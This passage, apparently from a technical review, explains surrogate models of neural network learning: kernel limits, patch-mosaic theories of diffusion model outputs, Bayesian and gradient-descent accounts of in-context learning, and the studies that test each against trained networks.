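where w₁² + w₂² is the kernel. If both weights start at 0.1, each must grow tenfold, the kernel rises from 0.02 to 2, and a follows the S-shaped curve of the deep linear network. If instead w₁ starts at 10 and w₂ at 0, training ends with w₁ at 10.0005 and w₂ at 0.1. The kernel has changed by 0.02%, and a has approached 1 along a plain exponential. The network has learned the task with almost the same feature that it started with.

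Making a layer very wide has much the same effect as a large w₁. With n neurons in a layer, each weight needs to change by only about 1/√n of its size, because the many small changes add up in the output. This change is about 1% for 10,000 neurons and approaches zero as n grows.

For some networks, this limit leaves out the most important part of what they learn. Word2vec's features are its word vectors, which would stay at their random starting values, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would be no closer to "queen" than to an unrelated word. The limit also lacks the plateaus and sudden transitions of the deep linear network, because the error along each of the kernel's patterns decays exponentially from the start.

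The kernel limit can still come fairly close to a practical network's accuracy. In 2019, Arora and colleagues calculated it for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The kernel classified about 77% of the test images correctly, about six percentage points fewer than the corresponding finite network without extras such as batch normalisation. But similar accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

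Whether an infinitely wide network's features stay fixed during training depends on how its weights scale with width. Under some scalings the features still change, but the equations are then much harder to solve.

### Why perfect training would only copy

The deep linear network and the kernel limit mainly describe how networks learn, whereas a theory of image generators predicts individual outputs. That theory starts from a puzzle about the training objective.

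A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a computer mixes each image with random noise, and the network predicts the clean image from the mixture

noisy image = √ᾱ · clean image + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

where ᾱ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, each in the direction of the network's current prediction. In the version that matters here, these steps involve no further randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same image.

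The loss is the squared error, and the best possible prediction has an exact formula. It is the average of all the training images, where each image has a weight proportional to

exp( −‖noisy image − √ᾱ · training image‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)) )

This is Bayes' rule under the assumption that the training images are the only images that exist. When there is a lot of noise, many training images have some weight. As the noise falls, the closest one gains weight, which pulls the image being generated closer to it and increases its weight further. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that the process can only end at a training image.

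A network that fully achieved its training objective would therefore only reproduce its training images. Trained diffusion models often produce new images, so they must fall short of the objective, and they must do so systematically for the results to look sensible. The surrogate for the coin network was the forecaster with the lowest possible loss. For a diffusion model, the surrogate with the lowest possible loss predicts the wrong images, so an explanation must instead account for how the trained network falls short of it.

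### Removing noise through a small window

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the cause in two restrictions built into convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Locality means the prediction for a pixel depends only on a window around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then worked out the function with the lowest loss among those that obey both restrictions.

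The solution is again a weighted average, but over patches instead of whole images. Locality alone gives the local score machine. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding window with the patch at the same position in every training image and averages the patches' centre pixels, giving more similar patches more weight. Adding equivariance gives the equivariant local score machine, which compares the window with training patches from all positions. Equivariance without locality only adds shifted copies of the training images to the average. Both local machines follow the approach of rational analysis, with the network's built-in restrictions as the constraints.

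Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1). The odds of white to black at each pixel are exp(2√ᾱ·S/(1 − ᾱ)), where S is the sum of the noisy pixel values in the window around it. Without a locality restriction, the window is the whole image, so every pixel gets the same odds and the image becomes entirely black or entirely white.

With a window of 3 × 3 pixels, each pixel has its own S. If S is 0.9, white has a weight of 93% when ᾱ = 0.5 and more than 99.9999% when ᾱ = 0.9, so the choice of colour becomes final as the noise falls. Every pixel ends up with the majority colour of its window. This allows patterns such as stripes two pixels wide, but not a single white pixel on a black background. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the size of the picture, even though the training set has only two.

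With ordinary training images, the result is what Kamb and Ganguli call a patch mosaic. They prove that if the process converges, each pixel takes the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Nearby pixels have overlapping surroundings, so they are consistent with each other, but distant parts of the picture can come from different training images.

### Comparing the images one by one

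Kamb and Ganguli trained two standard kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 and faces (CelebA). They gave the surrogate and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished images using r², which is 1 for a perfect match.

The theory does not predict the width of the surrogate's window, so Kamb and Ganguli calibrated it to the trained networks at each noise level. The width starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels towards the end.

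The reported median r² values for the best-matched network on each dataset are 0.94 to 0.96. Results for individual networks are sometimes slightly lower, ranging from 0.89 to 0.96, with 0.90 for both networks on CIFAR-10. These are high scores for predicting particular images that are often far from anything in the training data.

The surrogate also reproduces the networks' characteristic mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the surrogate did the same when given the same noise. According to the theory, this happens because the window is only a few pixels wide late in the process, so whether each part of the picture becomes a leg doesn't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

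The U-Net trained on faces was an exception, because the local score machine predicted it better than the equivariant one did. The ResNet's window can't exceed 17 × 17 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, but the U-Net can use the whole image, including the borders, to determine each pixel's position. This helps with faces, since eyes and mouths appear in much the same places in every picture.

Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which violate the locality assumption by letting each part of the image use information from every other part. Kamb and Ganguli applied the equivariant local score machine, unchanged, to a publicly available U-Net with attention. The median r² on 100 images fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying machine. In the largest group of cases, the network produced a recognisable object, while the surrogate produced a less coherent patchwork with a similar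 layout of colours.

### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Diffusion transformers have no built-in locality, yet they also generate new images. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured which input pixels affect a given output pixel in a U-Net and a transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. The patterns were similar, and both resembled the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser.

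The Wiener filter depends only on the correlations between pixels in the training images. It splits an image into independent components and keeps a fraction v/(v + σ²) of each one, where v is the component's variance in the data and σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 1, it keeps 90% of a component with variance 9 and 9% of one with variance 0.1. In varied photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so the filter estimates each pixel mostly from its neighbours.

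Lukoianov and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the data. They added a faint W-shaped mark in a random colour, always in the same place, to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net. When the noise was low enough to leave the mark visible, the pixels that influenced the output formed a W. On centred faces, the pattern of influence varied with the pixel's position and reflected long-distance correlations, such as those across the eyes. They conclude that convolution does not cause the locality and that the network mainly picks up patterns already in the data.

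The W is strong evidence about U-Nets, which can use the whole image and so must learn to be local. It is less relevant to Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet, whose design rules out distant pixels. The score machine's formula is the same in both cases because it requires predictions to be local, whatever the reason. A good match between images therefore can't show which explanation of locality is correct, but changing the training data can.

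Lukoianov and colleagues also built a surrogate that derives a separate window for each pixel from correlations in the data. This removes the need to measure windows in a trained network, but one threshold must still be chosen. The surrogate omits translation equivariance, which brought no improvement.

In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood rebuilt these surrogates and compared them with a different, larger network called NCSN++. The two sets of r² values for CIFAR-10 are:

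| Surrogate | Compared with a U-Net without attention (2025) | Compared with NCSN++ (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying machine | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Equivariant local score machine | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Windows derived from pixel correlations | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Patch model tuned to a network | not tested | 0.76 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The equivariant local score machine scores far lower here than Kamb and Ganguli's 0.90. The networks differ, and the scales may too, since the copying machine has a positive score in Kamb and Ganguli's attention test but negative scores in both columns here. Comparisons within a column are safer. In both columns, a linear filter with no patches scores higher than the equivariant local score machine, and every surrogate scores well below a second trained network.

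The ranking also depends on the error measure. The model with windows from pixel correlations had a lower mean squared error relative to NCSN++ than the Wiener filter did (0.043 against 0.055), but its r² was also lower.

The tuned model in the table shows how much free parameters help. Niedoba and colleagues started from a surrogate in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), whose patch averages match trained networks better than the copying machine's predictions do, except at high noise. They replaced its sharp-edged windows with adjustable weights and fitted these to a trained network's predictions, which raised r² from 0.67 to 0.73. Adding images generated by that network to the collection of patches raised it to 0.76. They measured these scores against a different network from the one used for fitting, so the gain is not just overfitting to one network.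 But the tuned model depends much more on a trained network than the original score machine does, and there is still a large gap between its predictions and those of the network it was tested against.

The second trained network is a demanding benchmark because diffusion models agree so closely. Niedoba and colleagues recount that models trained on the same data often turn the same noise into nearly identical images, even with different architectures. Others have found the same for models trained on separate parts of a dataset. A mosaic of training patches can explain this second finding only if the separate parts contain nearly equivalent patches.

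### Testing the theory without calibration

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, avoided the problem of calibrating the window by building networks with a window of known size. Their images use only K possible pixel values, and the noise replaces some of the pixels with random values. If α is the probability that the noise leaves a pixel alone, the best local and equivariant prediction gives each training patch a weight of e^(−βd), where d is the number of pixels that disagree with the noisy window and

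β = ln(1 + αK/(1 − α))

With K = 8 and α = 0.5, each disagreement divides the weight by nine. Nothing in this formula comes from the trained network's behaviour.

On CIFAR-10 images whose pixels each take one of eight values, the formula and the network chose the same most likely value 92% of the time with 3 × 3 windows, 89% with 5 × 5 and 82% with 7 × 7. Bechara and colleagues attribute the decline to sparse data. There are 134 million possible 3 × 3 patches but about 10^44 possible 7 × 7 patches, and they used only 5,000 training images, so large windows rarely have a close match in the training data. Agreement improved with more training images, which is consistent with this explanation.

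The derivation failed for masked diffusion, in which the noise hides pixels instead of changing them. The best local prediction uses only training patches that match every visible pixel exactly, and is undefined if there are none. Trained networks still give an answer in such cases. Bechara and colleagues got a much closer approximation by reusing the earlier formula and fitting β to the network. For 7 × 7 windows, the average divergence from the network fell from 3.37 to 0.19, even on inputs where an exact match existed. The fitted β was 4.4 for the smallest windows and 1.6 for the largest, and no theory yet predicts these values.

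The score machines are simple to state but take a lot of computation to run. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the equivariant version compares every pixel's window with about 51 million patches at every step. Niedoba and colleagues left it out of their tests on larger images partly for this reason. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) propose a much smaller, physics-based description of the early steps. It predicts that correlations between distant pixels spread roughly as heat does, at a rate set by a few constants instead of the whole training set. The predicted growth matched small convolutional models trained on a toy dataset and on MNIST, but the description does not predict which image will appear.

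The assumption that denoising is local may fail for part of the process. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* divides denoising into an early stage, when the image is still close to pure noise, and a late stage, when it resembles the data. Local denoisers work in both stages but necessarily fail in a narrow transition between them, which the paper locates in experiments on MNIST. A surrogate that uses small windows throughout would therefore be inaccurate during that transition, even if it predicts the earlier and later steps well.

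## Controlled experiments: does in-context learning match an ideal Bayesian learner?

Kamb and Ganguli's surrogate was an ideal denoiser with restrictions added. For in-context learning, the natural surrogate is an ideal Bayesian learner, like the statistician in the coin experiment. Experimenters can test it closely because they choose the data source and can calculate the ideal prediction at every position.

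The ideal learner starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible source before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the probability of the observed data under that source. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. The posterior prediction is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The coin statistician's formula, (h + 1)/(n + 2), is the posterior prediction under a prior that treats all biases as equally likely.

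### Two priors for one urn

A training set usually contains only some of the sources that could have occurred, which leaves two reasonable choices of prior. Suppose someone fills two urns with red and blue balls, picking each urn's percentage of red at random between 0 and 100, and gets 90% and 30%. A network trains only on draws with replacement from these two urns. It then sees a test sequence of three reds and one blue.

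A memorising predictor allows for only the two training urns. The 90% urn produces this sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, and the 30% urn with probability 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0189. The posterior probability of the 90% urn is therefore 0.0729/0.0918 = 0.794, and the predicted probability of red is 0.794 × 0.9 + 0.206 × 0.3 = 0.776. A generalising predictor allows for every urn that might have existed, so it uses the coin formula and predicts red with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.667.

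The memorising predictor is ideal for the training urns but can be badly wrong about new ones. If a new urn is 60% red, its forecast eventually settles at 0.30, because long sequences from that urn are more probable under a 30% red urn than under a 90% red one. The generalising predictor's forecast approaches 0.60. A network's forecast can also lie between those of the two predictors. For example, weighting the memorising forecast by 60% and the generalising forecast by 40% gives 0.733 after the three reds and one blue.

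### Tests with a known posterior

When there are too many sources to memorise, the two predictors give nearly the same predictions. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses tasks of this kind. In one, each sequence has its own hidden matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, revealed one pair at a time. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, and the ideal learner gives each a probability of 0.2. Training used 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings. On new matchings, a small transformer's predictions diverged from the ideal ones by an average of about 0.001 bits.

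The proof that the ideal learner has the lowest expected loss applies to every architecture, so it can't show which architectures will come close to that ideal. In a recall task, each network was given 16 pairs of symbols and then had to name the partner of one of those symbols. The transformer was right every time, while an LSTM, an older design that compresses earlier input into a fixed-size state, did no better than chance.

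Feder and Urbanke tested whether the transformer still matches the ideal learner on inputs unlike the training data. In one of their sources, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently of each other. The ideal learner is given this structure but has to learn the probabilities of the changes from the sequence. They then scrambled the labels so that the pairing from training no longer applied. An ideal learner that still uses the old pairing should keep making errors however long the sequence gets. After 1,024 symbols, this learner's loss on the next symbol was 2.299 bits higher than that of a predictor given the true source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher.

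In another test, they changed the source partway through a sequence. Changing the probabilities for both values should add twice as much loss as changing them for one. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, and they measured 0.350. This is weaker evidence than the scrambled-label result, because any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show the same doubling. With scrambled labels, the network reproduced the size of an error that training never rewarded.

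The match also depends on the network's size and training. When the pairing was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer networks had a loss 0.134 to 0.143 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the source. This gap is 0.124 for an ideal learner that ignores the pairing and 0.038 for one that assumes a pairing exists. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040. Testing only the two-layer networks might have led to the conclusion that transformers match the ideal learner that ignores the pairing.

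*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context (2026)* compares a transformer with a Gaussian process on real home prices in Sacramento. The transformer was trained on synthetic data from a chosen prior. Its predictions closely matched those of the Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby sales, where predictions depend most on the prior.

### Networks that pass up a lower training loss

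In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks so that the memorising and generalising predictors would give different predictions. Each task was a list w of eight numbers. The network saw up to 16 examples of an input x and a target y = w·x + noise, and had to predict each target from the earlier examples. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained the network only on those.

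The memorising predictor averages the training tasks' lists, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples by least squares but shrinks the estimate towards zero. If w were a single number, then with the experiments' noise variance of 0.25, one example with x = 1 and y = 1 would give an estimate of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

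With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences from the same tasks depended on the number of tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more sequences pushed the network towards the memorising predictor. Above it, they moved the network closer to ridge regression, which is surprising because the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss.

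Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network's inability to store so many tasks precisely could explain this result. They blurred the memorising predictor by replacing each training task with a cloud of similar ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor. They also found that the threshold only about doubled each time they doubled the length of w, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with that length. They did not test how the network computes its answers. Other researchers have suggested that it uses gradient descent within its layers.

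Raventós and colleagues call this learning non-Bayesian because the network departs from the ideal predictor for its training tasks. But ridge regression is the ideal Bayesian predictor for a different prior, the normal distribution the tasks were drawn from. This does not explain why training would select the predictor for the whole distribution when the network has seen only a sample of tasks from it.

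### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer with a rational analysis in which simplicity counts as well as loss. They trained small transformers on three kinds of task:

- In the urn task, the network predicts the next ball from an urn with 8 to 16 types of ball.
- The regression task is like the one above, with less noise.
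- In the classification task, the network sees items with labels and must label one more item, which is a noisy copy of one it has just seen. The memorising predictor recalls the labels from training and ignores the sequence, while the generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar items in the sequence.

In all three settings, increasing the number of training tasks made the network behave less like the memorising predictor and more like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the network resembled the generalising predictor early in training and the memorising one later, so it got worse at new tasks as training continued. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

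The surrogate treats training as if it were Bayesian inference about which of the two predictors to use. The network's output is a mixture, with weight p on the memorising predictor and 1 − p on the generalising one, where

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ·N^(1−α)·(L_G − L_M) − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training. L_M and L_G are the average losses of the memorising and generalising predictors on the training tasks, and K_M and K_G measure their complexity. At p = 0.6, as in the urn example, the left side is 0.41.

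The loss term corresponds to evidence. The memorising predictor fits the training tasks better, so evidence for it builds up during training. If the learner were ideal, it would make full use of every sequence, and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Neural networks improve increasingly slowly, roughly as a power law, and N^(1−α) represents this slowdown.

The complexity term corresponds to a prior that favours short programs. The shortest program for a predictor cannot generally be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression programs and used the smallest compressed size. The memorising predictor has to store every training urn, so its size grows with the number of tasks.

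This leaves three free parameters. α sets how quickly the returns from further training diminish, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ scales the evidence. The derivation is not strict about γ. The fit uses one value of γ for every number of tasks, even though γ includes a predictor's own loss, which changes with the number of tasks.

### Fit and prediction

Wurgaft and colleagues built 72 maps of network behaviour, each covering 11 networks trained on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, at many points in training. They fitted the three numbers to the networks' outputs on 80% of the conditions and kept the other 20% for testing. They describe the match as almost perfect on both sets. Averaged across all the maps, R² was 0.97 for regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and rank correlation was 0.97 for urns.

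These scores are a weaker test than they seem. A rank correlation ignores the size of the errors. The two predictors also often give similar answers, so a wrong mixture of them can still score well. After three reds and one blue, for example, the predictors give 0.667 and 0.776, so every mixture is within 0.055 of their midpoint.

A better test is whether the surrogate gives the right weight p. The researchers measured where each network lies between the two predictors, from 0 for generalising to 1 for memorising. They had not fitted the surrogate to this measure, but its weights correlated with it at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three tasks. Removing α made the surrogate switch to memorising much too soon, and removing β made it penalise complexity too heavily.

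The surrogate also gave a new prediction about when generalisation gives way to memorisation. The switch comes when the evidence equals the complexity penalty:

N* = [ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ·(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

If α = 0.5, the penalty is 10 and the evidence is 0.2·√N, the switch comes at N = 2,500. Adding tasks raises the penalty, because the list to memorise is longer, and weakens the evidence, because memorising is less useful when a large collection of urns resembles the full range. If the penalty doubles and the evidence halves, the switch comes at N = 40,000, sixteen times later. The time to memorisation should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. If the two predictors become nearly identical, the switch may never come.

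Experiments with urns confirmed the faster-than-proportional growth, but the last two switches came later than predicted. These runs gradually reduced the training step size. With a constant step size, some networks stopped partway towards the memorising predictor, although the formula predicts they would eventually reach it. Reducing the step size helped only under some conditions. In regression, it worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but failed with one of 5,000, and the surrogate can't explain this difference.

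The theory suggests that the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues is really a very late switch. Wurgaft and colleagues support this with regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks. As training continued, these networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but they approached the memorising predictor faster, which the distance to ridge regression alone would not show. The comparison is indirect, however, because these runs used an eighth of the noise and far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues had at their thresholds.

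### When the experimenter chooses the candidates

Fitting a mixture of two candidate predictors can show which one the network resembles more, but not that the network uses either. As with the coin formulas, a different predictor can give the same forecasts on the inputs tested. For example, after three reds and one blue, a generalising predictor that adds 0.15 to each count instead of 1 gives 0.733, the same as the 60/40 mixture. Testing many sequences rules out many such alternatives, but only those that someone has thought to compare.

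Wurgaft and colleagues chose as candidates the ideal predictors for the two distributions in the experiment. This choice affected what they could test. They left out early training, when some networks predict the average and neither candidate fits. In three classification conditions, their measure gave the two predictors about the same complexity, but the networks behaved much more like the memorising one. To restore the fit, they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, which amounts to another adjustment made after seeing the results. They also note that Park and colleagues needed four predictors to describe networks trained on Markov chains.

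A further problem, which Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, is that different posteriors can give the same prediction. Suppose a regression task has two unknown weights, and one example with x = (1, 1) and y = 1. One learner's posterior puts both weights near 0.5. Another's is split evenly between weights near (1, 0) and weights near (0, 1). For x = (1, −1), both posteriors give an average prediction of 0, although the second puts all its probability on answers close to 1 or −1.

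Their method recovers a posterior from the network's continuations. They gave a coin network a sequence of 5 ones and 27 zeros, let it generate a long continuation, and calculated the share of ones in the whole sequence. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of shares that closely matched the ideal posterior for the coin's bias. Starting from an empty sequence produced a nearly uniform distribution, matching the prior used in training.

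Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains. In all three, the recovered posterior moved from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew. At intermediate numbers of tasks, it moved back towards memorising during training. For urns, given 16 draws, the shift with the number of tasks appeared in the recovered posteriors but not in the network's predictions. In regression, a network trained on eight tasks matched the memorising posterior for familiar inputs, but matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior for an unfamiliar one.

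The regression mismatch may arise either because the network uses some third posterior or because the method doesn't work for regression. The method requires that order stops mattering in the network's long continuations, and nobody has shown that trained transformers meet this condition. It also can't show whether the network stores a posterior internally, which researchers have investigated by comparing the internal workings of meta-trained agents with those of Bayes-optimal ones.

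### The martingale test

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning in pretrained language models is a form of Bayesian inference. Nobody can write down the prior over texts for these models or calculate the ideal prediction, so Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea with a property that any Bayesian learner must have, whatever its prior.

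After three reds and one blue, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 2/3. Suppose it makes up a fifth ball by drawing from its own forecast. If the ball is red, the next forecast is 5/7, and if it is blue, 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before. A made-up ball carries no information about the urn, so it should not change the forecast on average. The same must hold for any number of made-up balls. Forecasts with this property form a martingale.

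The martingale property follows from exchangeability, which means that reordering the data doesn't change their probability. By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor treats order as irrelevant in sequences of every length if and only if its forecasts are posterior predictions for some prior over sources with independent draws. A violation of the martingale property therefore rules out every such prior, so the experimenter doesn't need to choose candidates to test.

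A network that violates the property could still be doing some form of Bayesian reasoning. For example, a Bayesian learner that assigns some probability to the urn being swapped partway through would correctly treat order as relevant. A network can also pass the test without learning well, since a predictor that always gives 0.5 passes. According to *From Drift to Coherence (2026)*, the property guarantees only a generalised kind of posterior, of which the Bayesian posterior is a special case.

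By this standard, even Wurgaft and colleagues' surrogate is not exactly Bayesian within a sequence. Its weights come from training and stay fixed as balls arrive, whereas a fully Bayesian learner would also update its 60/40 split between the two predictors. The mixture's forecast is 0.733 after three reds and one blue, but the average forecast falls to 0.727 after one made-up ball is added.

### What happened with language models

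Falck and colleagues tested six models from 2020 to 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT. In the simplest experiment, they gave a model 50 simulated coin flips and had it generate many continuations. They checked whether the average stayed the same at later positions, and whether neighbouring flips were related in the same way as more distant ones. For comparison, they ran the same checks on an ideal Bayesian learner.

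With continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within the ideal learner's range, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. With 100 flips, models fell outside the range more often. The models also failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve or sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. GPT-3.5 passed one bell-curve test but deviated in others.

One objection is that small errors add up in this test. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and in 63% of those of 100. Falck and colleagues raise this point, and it weakens the results for long sequences of coin flips. It is a less convincing explanation for the results of the bell-curve and patient tests, in which the continuations were only half as long as the data provided.

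Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrinks with more data. For an ideal learner, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread of the coin's estimated bias. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the ideal. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tests.

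These failures have practical consequences. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the martingale property, its estimate of the drug's effect can change simply because it generated more imaginary patients or generated them in a different order.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* accepts that these results rule out exact Bayesian prediction. Transformers use the position of each example, so changing the order of the examples can change the answer. But the paper argues that a model can still have nearly the same total loss as a Bayesian learner if its forecasts stay close to the learner's along the sequence. The 60/40 mixture shows how small the effect of order can be, since it gives red followed by blue a probability of 0.1587 and blue followed by red 0.1577.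 A failed martingale test can't show whether language models are this close to some Bayesian learner.

*Martingale Score (2025)* extends the test to models that reason before answering. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes after reasoning. For a Bayesian reasoner, the initial belief should not predict the direction of the change on average. If models that start out confident tend to become more confident, their reasoning is reinforcing the initial view instead of responding to evidence. This version needs neither a known prior nor exchangeable data, so researchers can apply it to open-ended questions for which no ideal answer is available.

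## Controlled experiments: does in-context learning match gradient descent?

According to one proposal, transformers such as those of Raventós and colleagues reach their answers by acting as if they trained a small model on the examples they read. In this account, gradient descent adjusts the small model's weights, not the transformer's own, as the transformer processes its input. Unlike an ideal Bayesian learner, this surrogate specifies a procedure for reaching the answer.

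### One layer, one gradient step

Suppose each example is an input x with a target y, and the small model predicts y as w·x. Its loss on N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/N)·Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η from zero gives w = (η/N)·Σ yᵢxᵢ. The small model's prediction for a new input x_q is then

(η/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

An attention layer can produce this sum directly. It calculates a key and a value for each example, and a query for the new input. The dot product of key and query determines how much of each value goes into the output. Standard attention passes these products through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the products themselves as weights. If the keys are the xᵢ, the query is x_q and the values are the yᵢ times η/N, the output of linear attention is exactly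 the prediction above.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = 2x. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent from w = 0 gives w = (0.2/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3, while the true answer is 6. The attention layer also predicts 3, but by different arithmetic. It multiplies the inputs 1 and 2 by the query, 3, to get 3 and 6, uses these to weight the targets 2 and 4, and scales the total of 30 by 0.1. The layer never computes the weight 1.0, so gradient descent matches its output exactly but is only an as-if description of how it computes that output.

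### Constructed, optimal and learned weights

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights that make a linear attention layer perform a step of gradient descent. That proves only that such weights exist, so they also trained a layer from scratch on random regression tasks, each with 10 examples and 10-dimensional inputs. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step, using the step size that made gradient descent itself most accurate rather than fitting it to the trained layer. The two had the same loss and made almost the same predictions.

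The trained layer and gradient descent also agreed out of distribution, where both did badly. The worked example shows that gradient descent fails there because a step size that suits the training inputs is too large for bigger ones. One step gives the small model a weight equal to the true weight times a factor, which is η times the average of x², or 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If the inputs were twice as large, the factor would be 2, and the model's weight would be twice the true weight. The trained layer made the same errors as gradient descent, although training never rewarded them.

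Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. After a simple rescaling, the two matched, and a layer with their average had the same loss as either. This is mechanistic evidence, which few other surrogates have.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that the linear attention layer with the lowest loss takes one gradient step from zero when inputs and task weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. This remains true when the targets come from a random neural network instead of a linear rule, apparently because a single linear layer can't use the extra structure.

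*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proved that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes smaller steps in the directions with more variation, which is called preconditioning. When inputs vary equally in all directions and there is no noise, the paper's formula gives a step size of N/(N + d + 1) for N examples with d-dimensional inputs, or 0.48 for 10 examples in 10 dimensions.

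The optimum predicts how a trained model behaves only if training reaches it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does for one linear layer, given infinitesimal steps, unlimited training tasks and suitable starting weights. In their solution, a layer trained on prompts of 10 one-dimensional examples has a step size of 10/12 built into its weights, so its predictions will be about 17% too small however many examples it sees later.

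Zhang and colleagues also proved that the layer fails when the distribution of inputs changes, even if it was trained on many input distributions. In their experiments, larger transformers with non-linear layers performed better under such changes. The single gradient step thus describes the simplified layer well but would incorrectly predict how the larger networks fail.

A match with the one-step algorithm doesn't show which architecture a network has either. According to *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023), gated recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and have no attention layers, learn the same algorithm.

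### More layers

Each additional layer could take another gradient step. In the worked example, the weight would go from 1.0 to 1.5 and then 1.75, halving the remaining error each time. But the deeper linear transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

A modified procedure called GD++ matched the deeper networks. Before each step, it shrinks the inputs, most strongly in the directions where they are largest. Plain gradient descent learns quickly in those directions and slowly in the others, so evening them out speeds up learning. The match for a five-layer network was almost perfect, but it required tuning ten additional numbers, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss. The evidence is therefore weaker than for one layer, because the surrogate is more flexible and the check on the weights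 no longer works.

The theory also becomes weaker with depth. For two layers with restricted weights, Ahn and colleagues proved that two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate are optimal. For more layers, they proved only that certain gradient methods, including a version of GD++, correspond to critical points, where the loss is locally flat but not necessarily at a minimum. In experiments with three layers, the loss at these points was close to zero, which suggests that they might be optimal.

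### Where gradient descent and Bayes agree

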